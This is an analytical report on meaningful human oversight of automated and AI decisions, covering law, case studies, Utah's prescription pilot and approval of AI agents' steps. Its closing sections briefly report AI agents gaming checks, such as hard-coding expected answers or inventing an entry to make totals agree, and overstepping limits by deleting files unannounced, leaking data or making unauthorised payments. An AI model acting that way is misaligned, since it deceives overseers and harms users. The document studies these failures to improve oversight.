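The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who has little control over a system but takes the blame when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the technology and the company behind it.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the first death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, in March 2018. Uber expected its test driver to keep her hands over the wheel and her foot over the brake without touching either, because that would switch off the self-driving mode. Before the crash, she had had nothing to do for 19 minutes. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but had no category for someone crossing the road outside a marked crossing. It spent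 about four seconds classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react.

Prosecutors charged the driver and not the company. Chiodo and colleagues write that the law failed to hold Uber accountable at all, which goes slightly too far, because Uber reached a private settlement with the victim's family. The driver was also partly to blame. She had been looking down for six seconds, allegedly at her phone, and an attentive driver might have seen the pedestrian without any warning. But her fault doesn't excuse Uber, which had given her a job that demands more sustained attention than most people can manage, as Bainbridge had explained 35 years earlier.

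### Whether explanation blurs responsibility

Chiodo and colleagues also claim that there is an "unavoidable" trade-off between explaining a system and assigning responsibility for its results. They use a model from the theory of computation in which a machine can pause to consult an outside source, in this case a person. They call a consultation a "real query" if the answer can change which results are still possible.

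They use this model to distinguish three arrangements. In "trivial monitoring", the bank's analyst can only let the software's block go ahead or stop it. In "endpoint action", the software finishes its work and offers her several options, such as blocking the payment or holding it overnight, and her choice determines the outcome. In "involved interaction", the software asks her questions as it works, such as whether the customer is travelling, and uses her answers to continue.

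Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction because each question reveals something about what the software is doing, so that one large black box becomes several smaller ones. However, a long exchange makes it hard to tell whose contribution caused a bad result. A single approval at the end makes the person's role clear but leaves the software's work hidden.

The points system from earlier is a counterexample. It gave a payment 70 points, including 35 for a new payee and 25 for an unusual hour, and it raised an alert at 60. Suppose it asks one analyst whether the hour is normal where the customer is, and another whether the customer has confirmed the payee. Each yes removes the points for that factor. If the first analyst wrongly says yes and the second correctly says no, the score falls to 45 and a fraudulent payment goes through. Anyone can restore the 25 points, which brings the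 score back to 70, and see that the first analyst's answer made the difference. The exchange is both explainable and easy to attribute. Chiodo and colleagues consider exchanges with no fixed number of questions, but the same check works for an exchange of any length if the rules are readable and the bank records the answers.

If both analysts wrongly say yes, the score falls to 10, and correcting only one answer still leaves it below 60. Neither mistake made the difference by itself, but together they let the fraud through. Responsibility can therefore be unclear even in a perfectly readable system, because several people contributed. Readable rules only make this easier to see.

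The trade-off is more realistic for a language model that questions an analyst, since changing one of her answers may change all the questions that follow, and nobody can neatly recompute the result. But it is still avoidable. The other half of the claim is also weaker than it looks, because a single approval at the end of an opaque process shows who signed but not that she deserves the blame, as Chiodo and colleagues' own warnings about scapegoats imply.

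For cases where nobody can identify the cause, they suggest learning from British asbestos litigation. Several employers had exposed the same workers to asbestos, and nobody could tell whose fibres had caused a worker's mesothelioma, a type of cancer. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Parliament soon changed this rule for mesothelioma, so that a victim could claim the full amount from any one of the employers. Parliament's rule would also suit the bank's customer better, because she could claim the full amount from the bank, which could then argue with the software's vendor about their shares.

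### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

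The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, since a company can add an employee who approves everything. Palmiotto (2024), in *When is a decision automated?*, argues that legal definitions fit real systems badly because these systems often assist officials instead of replacing them. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a person really made a decision.

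In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited a company's ability to avoid responsibility for a score by saying that someone else made the decision (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores of how likely people are to repay. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA would not disclose how it had weighted the applicant's data. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no way to get an explanation, since the lender cannot explain the score and the agency would not have to.

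A loan officer whose signature is required is in the loop under Baum and Laux's definition, but after SCHUFA her signature might not take the decision out of Article 22. On Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of the judgment, Article 22 can still apply even if she has real power to decide otherwise. The Court did not say what rate of agreement counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. But a high rate of agreement is ambiguous evidence, because an officer who examines every file carefully will also often agree with an accurate score.

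A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court held that she was entitled to learn, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

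The phrase "actually applied" appears to rule out an explanation that sounds plausible but does not reflect how the decision was made. The Court's example is a counterfactual, which can be true even of a model that nobody can interpret, so the judgment does not require lenders to use interpretable models. Under the judgment, however, a lender cannot answer an applicant by saying that nobody understands the software.

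### Meaningful involvement in British law

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in UK law with provisions that took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

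Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, so a future government could loosen the test without a new Act.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the test in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, consider the relevant facts, and have the authority to change the result. She should review every decision before it takes effect, and the organisation should record her involvement. Spot-checking decisions or having designed the system is not enough. The ICO says freezing a bank account can be a significant decision. Under its draft test, a bank that lets software freeze accounts and has an analyst reverse mistakes afterwards is making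 solely automated decisions. The bank may do this, but it must give its customers the safeguards.

Most employers the ICO questioned about recruitment software said that it only supported their decisions, according to *Meaningful human involvement*. The ICO concluded that in practice they were using it to make solely automated decisions. In its case study, software rates candidates red, amber or green, and a manager reads the green applications carefully but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Each rejection requires her click, but the ICO treats that click as a rubber stamp, so the rejections count as automated decisions while her decisions about green candidates count as human ones.

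Employers can respond by reviewing every candidate properly or by accepting that they automate rejections and providing the safeguards. Giving them this choice is sensible because it removes some of the incentive to pretend that a person properly reviewed each rejection. A candidate may be better off with an openly automated rejection that she can contest than with a two-second review that supposedly makes contesting the decision unnecessary. The guidance is not final, and the ICO still has to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

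The British Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services, although the case for human approval is strongest in their work. Their decisions about individuals count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would therefore seem not to count as entirely automated if an officer could have rejected the recommendation, even if the officer never looked at it.

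### What the EU AI Act requires

The GDPR protects people whose data an organisation uses. The EU's AI Act instead regulates AI systems according to their use, much like product safety law, and puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants or help judges. The Act excludes systems for detecting financial fraud from this category, so those duties apply to the bank's loan software but not to its fraud software. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover most of the intelligence and targeting software in the earlier examples.

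Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, which preserves part of the record an auditor needs. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) summarises what overseers must be able to do, which includes understanding the system's limits, detecting anomalies, overriding outputs and stopping the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the logs for at least six months.

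These articles do not generally require a person to approve each decision. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so a veto or a power to stop the system may be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work if it would be disproportionate. The second check adds little if both people make the same mistake because the photograph is blurred.

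Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a seriously harmful decision on a high-risk system. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that a person actually made with the system's help, which partly answers Palmiotto's criticism. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It may be able to do this without knowing how the model works. For example, it could say that a low score led a loan officer to examine the applicant's debts, and that the officer refused the loan because of them.

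Most of this is not yet in force. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, though separate rules apply to public authorities. The postponement also covers the rules that define a high-risk system, so people will probably be unable to use Article 86 until the new dates. The GDPR still applies in the meantime, and the wider package's proposed changes to it are still under negotiation, according to White & Case's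 *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Whether a duty to "remain aware" can be enforced

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first time EU law has explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias. They see several obstacles to enforcing this requirement.

Awareness is a state of mind, which courts often have to infer, as when they decide whether a killing was intentional. But they can rarely identify automation bias from a single decision. An officer who accepted one wrong score may have been biased, or may have weighed the evidence and made an honest mistake. To tell the difference, a court would need many of her decisions, or an experiment that recreates her working conditions, which would usually cost too much.

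The court would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a recruitment system whose provider considers it fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system selects three of 10 women and four of 10 men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, and the system fails the provider's test. But an overseer could reasonably conclude that a difference of one candidate is not evidence of unfairness. She also has to apply discrimination law, which the provider's threshold does not define. If she lets the selection stand, it is hard to prove that she did so because of bias.

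The duty to address automation bias falls on the provider, although the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should be read to extend this duty to deployers. They also argue that a notice telling overseers they may be biased is not enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Their reading is persuasive, but no court has yet adopted it.

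Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that Article 14 names the tendency to trust a system too much but not the tendency to trust it too little. They warn that a cautious provider might therefore design its software to encourage overrides, including overrides of correct outputs. They propose that the technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases.

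Until then, they expect courts to rely on experts who examine working conditions, for instance by checking the timestamps of decisions for signs of inattention. This makes the duty partly enforceable. A regulator can't prove what an officer was aware of at a given moment, but it can establish that she had 40 seconds per file and no training. A deployer that passes this examination may still be making automated decisions under the GDPR, because the test in SCHUFA is how strongly the decision depended on the score.

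### Weapons and the software that recommends targets

American weapons policy puts responsibility on commanders. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023, requires those who authorise or operate a weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not have to approve every shot. The directive also requires realistic testing and controls that trained operators can understand. Senior officials must review most weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, once before development and again before use.

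The Directive covers weapon systems. It defines semi-autonomous weapons to include those that point out or rank possible targets for an operator, provided that the operator selects the target. It therefore covers software built into a weapon even if the software only makes recommendations. Maven is a separate program that combines intelligence and proposes a list of buildings. Because it is not a weapon, it would not need the senior review required for a drone that chose its own target.

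At Minab, a person selected the target and the missile flew to it, so the Directive's rules on autonomy were of little relevance, although a list of targets can shape a strike more than anything in the missile. The commander still has a duty under the law of war to take feasible precautions to verify a target. That duty is the same whether the wrong information came from software, a card index or a colleague. Investigators therefore know whom to question, but the duty doesn't specify how much checking a software recommendation needs.

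### What would show that involvement was real

A written policy proves little about how an organisation reviews decisions in practice, though an organisation defending its procedure will probably cite it first. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but the EDPS reports that they were overworked and poorly trained, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. A regulator who read only the rules would have missed these constraints and concluded that advisers had full power over the decision.

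*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection regulator (AEPD), recommends examining the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests records that would help show these qualities. An organisation can demonstrate capacity by setting a maximum workload for each shift and showing that it kept to it. It can demonstrate authority by showing that reviewers may halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. It can demonstrate competence by testing reviewers periodically without the software and retraining them when the software changes. Where two people must check a serious decision, it can record how often they disagree, since two reviewers who never disagree may not be reviewing separately.

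DLA Piper warns that an override rate near zero can mean either excellent software or excessive trust in it. A regulator can get some idea which is true by comparing overrides with errors. Suppose the bank's analyst overrode 10 of 10,000 flags. If an independent investigation of a sample suggests that 2% of the flags were wrong, there were about 200 errors, and she corrected at most 5% of them. If only 0.1% were wrong, there were about 10 errors, and she may have caught them all.

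Investigators have to sample cases where the reviewer accepted the system's output as well as those where she changed it. The EDPS mentions 10% of the logs as a possible sample and says it should include both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. In the ICO's recruitment example, the manager reads the successful candidates' files carefully but only glances at the red ones, so investigators who sampled only successful candidates would miss the cursory reviews.

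A regulator can also look at what happened after earlier mistakes. The EDPS recommends looking for underlying causes instead of a scapegoat, and building the lessons into training and the system itself. If the bank's file on a wrongly frozen account ends with a warning to the analyst, the bank has probably been using her as a crumple zone. A better file would record how long she had for the case, what the screen showed her, whether other analysts had made the same mistake, and what the bank changed. The EDPS adds that if a system needs frequent human correction to avoid harm, the organisation should fix it before putting it into use.

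## How the arrangement changes with the use and with capability

An organisation that has settled who answers for its decisions still has to choose whether to keep people in the loop or on it. A model's opacity doesn't determine the choice, because the same opaque model may need a person's approval in one use and only occasional checks in another. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) recommends keeping people in the loop where the risk is high or medium, as in many clinical decisions, and on the loop where it is low. It recommends on-the-loop oversight for fraud detection because people can limit the harm by monitoring and intervening periodically, without slowing the work.

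Risk is a sensible starting point, but a single rating leaves out too much, including how much time there is to decide. Responding to an incoming missile and choosing which buildings to bomb both put lives at stake, but the first decision must be made in seconds, while there may be weeks to make the second. Kandikatla and Radeljić themselves acknowledge that human review can cause harmful delays in emergencies.

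### What decides the arrangement

An error matters most when nobody can undo it. If a bank wrongly blocks a card payment, the customer may be embarrassed at a till, but the bank can lift the block within minutes, so an analyst who corrects mistakes afterwards can repair most of the harm. When the harm can't be repaired, only an approval or a veto beforehand protects the person affected.

One of the two possible errors can also do more harm than the other. If a benefits agency wrongly pays a claimant, it loses money, but if it wrongly refuses her, she may be unable to buy food. The agency could therefore let software grant claims but require an official to approve refusals.

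Approval also takes time. If the official has to sign off on a decision but can't gather and weigh the evidence before it takes effect, she will sign without reviewing it. The organisation then has to choose between setting limits in advance, relying on a veto that may come too late, and not using the system.

An organisation can safely withdraw people only if it later learns how often the system was wrong. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as defence, banking and aviation. A development lead at a company that plans airline crews' schedules told them that AI is most valuable for repairing schedules in real time, because feedback arrives in seconds, and least valuable in monthly planning, where feedback takes weeks. About 10,000 crew members at airlines that use his company's system look at the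 results and wonder why they didn't get the shifts they wanted. A benefits agency has no such check if wrongly refused claimants give up.

What an organisation has learned about a system is less reliable for new kinds of cases, because test results apply only to cases like the ones tested. A person can help with an unfamiliar case if she has information the system lacks. But if she learned the job from the system's outputs, the case may be unfamiliar to her too.

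Finally, how much users must check depends on whether the system can identify its doubtful outputs. The crew-planning lead described an "8 out of 10 correct" problem. If users can't tell which two of ten answers are wrong, they have to check all ten or accept the errors. If the system could reliably mark the doubtful ones, they could check only those.

### Four decisions compared

The table shows how these criteria apply to four decisions. In the security example, software detects a laptop sending files to an unknown server at night and can disconnect the laptop from the network. In the strike example, software proposes a building as a target.

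| | Card-fraud block | Security alert | Benefit refusal | Strike nomination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of an error** | A refused purchase or a stolen sum | Lost work or a successful intrusion | A household without income | Civilian deaths |
| **Can anyone undo it?** | Usually, within minutes | Usually, if the software only disconnects a laptop | The money, but not an eviction | No |
| **Time available** | Seconds | Minutes | Days or weeks | Weeks for a building, minutes for a vehicle |
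| **Is the truth learned later?** | Often, when the customer replies | Often for alerts, seldom for missed intrusions | Only after an appeal or a recheck | Sometimes late, sometimes never |
| **Novelty** | Thieves change methods | Intruders change methods | Stable rules, varied lives | The enemy hides and deceives |
| **Can the system flag its doubts?** | The bank can test this on many cases | Testable for known attacks only | Missing papers are easy to flag, unusual circumstances are not | Hard to test with few known outcomes |
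| **Suitable arrangement** | On the loop, with random checks | On the loop for one laptop, in the loop for a whole network | In the loop for refusals | In the loop, with independent evidence |

The last row assigns an arrangement to each action because one system may need several. If security software wrongly disconnects a single laptop, it causes an inconvenience. If the same software shut down a hospital's network, it could interrupt treatment, so a person should approve that step unless waiting would clearly do more harm.

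The benefit refusal can wait for a real review, but officials can do one only if the agency gives them the time. If they read the proposed grants carefully and glance at the refusals, they will repeat the manager's mistake in the British regulator's recruitment example. Automatic grants also need random checks, because if a grant was wrong, the agency may demand the money back after the claimant has spent it.

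The strike needs human approval, but approval can still fail. At Minab, people reviewed the site several times against the same outdated record. A useful approval rule would therefore name the independent evidence the reviewer has to see, such as a recent image.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

An organisation can have people review only some cases, letting the software decide those where its confidence is high and refer the rest to a person. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of oversight "handover", in which people take over when a system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. They consider it less demanding than checking all of a system's outputs for errors.

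Suppose the bank's software sorts 1,000 alerts into frauds and false alarms. It sorts 800 with high confidence and gets 8 (1%) of them wrong. It sorts the other 200 with low confidence and gets 40 (20%) wrong, for a total of 48 errors. The bank's analyst overrides half of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones.

| What she reviews | Errors left among the 800 | Errors left among the 200 | Total |
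|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| All 1,000 alerts | 44 | 28 | 72 |
| Only the 200 unsure alerts | 8 | 28 | 36 |

If the reviewer checks every alert, she makes the results worse. Among the confident alerts, she corrects 4 errors but overturns about 40 right outputs. Among the unsure alerts, she corrects 20 errors and overturns only 8 right outputs. Her skill is the same in both groups, but the unsure group has far more errors to correct and fewer right outputs to overturn. Reviewing only the unsure alerts improves the results and, at 60 alerts an hour, takes her a little over three hours instead of nearly 17.

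She is 10 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one, so by the override formula, her review reduces errors in any group where more than 1 output in 11, or about 9%, is wrong. If all errors cost the same, the bank should refer only those groups to her. If accepting a wrong output costs 10 times as much as overturning a right one, the threshold falls to about 1%, and reviewing even the confident group would leave the total cost of errors about the same.

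These figures assume that she reviews doubtful alerts as well as ordinary ones. But the cases that are hard for the software may be hard for her too. If she overrode only 40% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones in the unsure group, she would correct 16 errors and add 16, leaving the total at 48. The bank therefore has to measure her performance on the cases it refers to her. Referral may also help her concentrate, since one in five of the alerts she sees is wrong instead of one in 20.

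### When the software is confident and wrong

Referral fails if the software's confidence is misleading. If the 48 errors were spread evenly, 4.8% of outputs would be wrong in both groups, and the unsure group would contain about 10 errors. The analyst would correct five of them but overturn about 10 right outputs, and the other 38 errors would never reach her. The final total would be about 53 errors, more than the 48 without review.

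This can happen to a system that was reliable when the bank tested it. If thieves invent a method that looks like ordinary shopping, the software may dismiss 30 more frauds as false alarms with high confidence. Errors in the confident group would rise from 8 to 38, but the analyst's queue would look the same, so she might report that the software was working well.

The bank can detect this by also checking a random sample of the confident alerts. A sample of 300 should contain about three errors if 1% are wrong, and about 14 if the thieves have succeeded. The bank can spread these checks over several weeks, but it will then discover the problem later.

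The bank can also use fixed rules to refer cases to a person regardless of the software's confidence, such as any payment above a certain sum. These rules still protect customers when the software reports high confidence, if it records the relevant facts correctly. They won't catch every new fraud, so the bank also needs the random sample.

### Withdrawing people in stages

Organisations can move to referral gradually, after first having people review everything. Nearly all the practitioners in Bosch and colleagues' study agreed that people are currently in the loop by default, and many expected them to move to on the loop. A consultant on autonomous underwater vehicles for energy companies wanted people in the loop at the start, but said organisations could "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew.

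He also described what happens when engineers skip a stage. They gave a $5 million underwater vehicle more autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests, relying instead on results from when it had less autonomy. In a later test, it went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency shutdown. The engineers lost little because the test took place in a controlled environment with a working fail-safe.

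Policy and law, as well as technical readiness, determine whether people stay in the loop. One bank in the study has a policy of requiring a person in the loop for all its AI systems. A defence architect said his organisation cannot move people to on the loop, whatever the technology can do, because national law makes people responsible for lethal decisions. He expected the law to change quickly in an active conflict. If he is right, the decision to withdraw people could result from wartime pressure rather than test results.

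The study is useful evidence of what practitioners expect, but it can't show that their plans are safe. Bosch and colleagues chose participants for their variety and experience, so the results don't represent industry as a whole. They also studied generative AI in software-intensive systems, which is a different use from scoring payments or choosing targets.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing a staged withdrawal of human oversight in medicine. In January 2026 the state began a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. State and federal laws technically don't allow this, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

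A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The software looks for a more recent prescription in an outside database, then asks about her condition, side effects, allergies and other medicines. If it finds a renewal appropriate, it can extend the prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new medicine, change the treatment or renew controlled substances.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) divides the pilot into three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews each renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, physicians review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

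In Baum and Laux's terms, physicians begin in the loop and then move to asynchronous supervision on the loop. In the second phase, the patient may have taken the pills before a physician finds a mistake. Pharmacists provide another check, since the software labels its renewals as AI-generated and they can send any they doubt to a physician.

Throughout the pilot, the system must also send a request to a physician if the case is complex, falls outside the guidelines or contains conflicting information, and patients can ask for a physician at any point. A second company, Legion, has a similar agreement for psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's software must refer patients immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy, among other things. These fixed rules don't require the software to estimate its own uncertainty, but it still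 has to ask the right questions and recognise answers that call for a referral.

### What the early results can support

After five months, the software had recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information before approving the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious. At these rates, 1,000 requests would include about 65 recommended renewals on which physicians wanted more information and 87 referrals they considered overcautious.

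A second physician then reviewed the questioned renewals and usually agreed with the software. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians supported the renewal in 97% of cases. This figure is biased in the software's favor because second physicians reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so they could raise the rate of agreement but not lower it. A fairer test would also give them a sample of the renewals that the first physician had approved.

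The physicians worked for Doctronic and used the information its software had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the software failed to ask about a new symptom, the record could look complete to both physicians. To test for such omissions, a physician would have to question some patients herself without seeing the software's notes. Utah has started an independent review, and state slides list third-party validation of the reported data among the pilot's improvements.

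The first phase is also too small to rule out rare harm. Even if physicians found no serious error in 250 patients, the 3/n rule would show only that the rate was probably below 1.2%. The permitted list contains 191 drugs, so if each patient renewed one, there would be fewer than two patients per drug on average. Physicians could easily miss a mistake that affects a single drug.

The second phase should provide much better evidence, but accounts differ on how many renewals will be reviewed. The agreement requires physicians to review all renewals for 1,000 patients, whereas Fierce Healthcare writes that the company will check 10% of cases. If the phase covered 1,000 renewals, finding no errors would support an error rate below 0.3% if all were reviewed, but only below 3% if 10% were. The state should settle which plan applies before the phase begins.

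It should also set a pass mark. The agreement's review plan lists what to measure, including how often the physicians and the software agree, but doesn't state what rate would be good enough to move on. The Utah Department of Commerce's letter to the state's medical licensing board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), requires only that Doctronic demonstrate "consistent safety" first. A number chosen in advance would make it harder for the company or the state to call a disappointing result a success.

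### The dispute over moving on

Eleven of the board's 14 members had asked the state to suspend the pilot in April. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That review is a good reason to continue the first phase, but not to start the second. The American College of Physicians later urged the board to oppose that step to autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence showed them to be safe and effective.

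The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so the state has not rushed to withdraw human oversight. At about three months, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, although outside testers had found weaknesses when they deliberately tried to misuse the software. There was no robust evidence of benefit yet, which makes it harder to decide whether to move to the next phase, because officials can't weigh a small risk to patients against a benefit that nobody has measured.

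Doctronic could also change the system between phases. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune it to approve more renewals, because physicians had found many of its referrals overcautious. That would save physicians' time, but the newly approved cases would be ones the software previously referred to physicians, where errors are probably more common. The company would need to test these cases separately, since the earlier agreement rate covers only those the software recommended for renewal at the time.

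In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, considers most of the pilot's medicines low-risk but warns of "scope creep", in which people approve one use of AI and soon have much more of it than they planned. Doctronic hopes to add injectable medicines once it has shown that the system is safe. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the experiment also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI. Expansion isn't a fault in itself, but each new medicine or company needs its own evidence, as the underwater vehicle's engineers discovered.

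### The work that remains

People who no longer approve each decision still have to examine samples, which can be dull. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months while they supervised an AI learning assistant. Each week, every tutor had to review at least five of the assistant's past conversations with students and comment on its behaviour.

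The tutors disliked the repetition and couldn't see whether their comments changed anything. The team used the comments to update the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality first. A filter that let the tutors choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, and they liked sharing examples with one another. But changes to the screen didn't remove their doubt about whether the work mattered.

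Eight tutors in one course can't show how physicians or fraud analysts would react, but the problem is likely to arise wherever people review past cases and never hear what happened next. Utah could tell its physicians which of their objections led to a new rule or the removal of a drug. Letting reviewers choose their own cases is riskier because a sample of the most interesting cases can't be used to estimate an error rate, so they would also need a random set.

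### Whether better systems need less supervision

Staged withdrawal assumes that supervision can loosen as a system proves reliable. This is reasonable for a fixed task, because as errors become rarer, a reviewer's time is better spent on samples and doubtful cases. The MASAI trial supports a cautious version of this view, since its measured results justified removing most second readings of mammograms. The practitioners who expect to move from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight may well be right about tasks of this kind.

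The opposite forecast is that more capable systems will need more supervision, or at least a harder kind. Mitchell and colleagues point out that older systems usually produced one prediction or score, which a reviewer could compare with the right answer. Generative systems produce long texts and programs that often have no single right answer. An analyst may need a minute to check a flagged payment but a day to check a 40-page report on a suspected fraud ring.

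Work can improve without becoming harder to check. If an agent spends hours matching two sets of accounts, the bank can confirm in seconds that the totals agree. But a quick test can mislead. The totals could agree because the agent invented an entry to cover the difference. One practitioner told Bosch and colleagues that evaluations must check for agents that "cheat" by writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem.

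More reliable software can still make more errors in total if the bank uses it for more decisions. If new software cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.2%, but the bank uses it for 100,000 decisions a day instead of 1,000, daily errors rise from 20 to 200. Whether this is an improvement depends on how well people made the other 99,000 decisions before. Even if they made more errors, the bank now has many more automated decisions to supervise.

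Errors by AI agents can do more harm because agents act as well as advise. Mitchell and colleagues list agents that delete files without telling the user, leak sensitive information, exploit software vulnerabilities and make unauthorised payments. One mistake can also affect every later step. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of a serious error at each step, and the steps are independent, a 100-step task has about a 9.5% chance of at least one such error. If developers cut the rate to 0.01% per step but users then gave the agent 1,000-step tasks, the chance per task would still be about 9.5%.

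### Approving an agent's every step

Making an agent ask before it acts is the obvious safeguard and puts the user in the loop at every step, but repeated approvals wear down her attention, an effect Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". Each request also interrupts her own work, and the quickest way to get back to it is to say yes.

To judge a request properly, she may need to know the agent's plan, its earlier actions, the tools it has used and the information it has exchanged with other agents. This material is long and changes quickly. According to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers cope by treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time, but an agent can depart from its plan, and tests can miss faults.

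An organisation can reduce the number of approval requests by sorting actions according to their consequences. Suppose the bank's agent asks for approval 100 times while investigating a suspicious account. Of these requests, 95 are to read records or draft notes, and five are to do something outside the file, such as freezing the account or writing to the police. The bank could let the agent read and draft within a fixed set of records without asking, and require approval for the other five actions. The analyst could then spend several minutes on each request.

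This arrangement applies the earlier criteria to each action separately, so it can miss harmful combinations. An agent allowed to read customer files and search the web could put private details into a search, though neither permission looks dangerous by itself. The bank has to test combinations of permissions, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. They add that testing such sequences thoroughly costs too much for most organisations.

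Another approach lets the agent decide when to ask. Mitchell and colleagues describe Anthropic's guidance as emphasising that the user gives instructions at the start and the agent returns to the user when it needs to. This avoids many pointless interruptions but, as with referral by confidence, an agent that doesn't recognise a dangerous step won't ask about it. The bank should therefore combine the agent's own questions with fixed approval rules and random checks of completed work.

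Records of approvals and interruptions alone can't show whether people are supervising well. A user who stops approving individual steps may have stopped supervising, or she may have moved to on-the-loop oversight and be watching for trouble. The second is more likely if she still interrupts the agent when it goes wrong. The bank could test this by planting errors.

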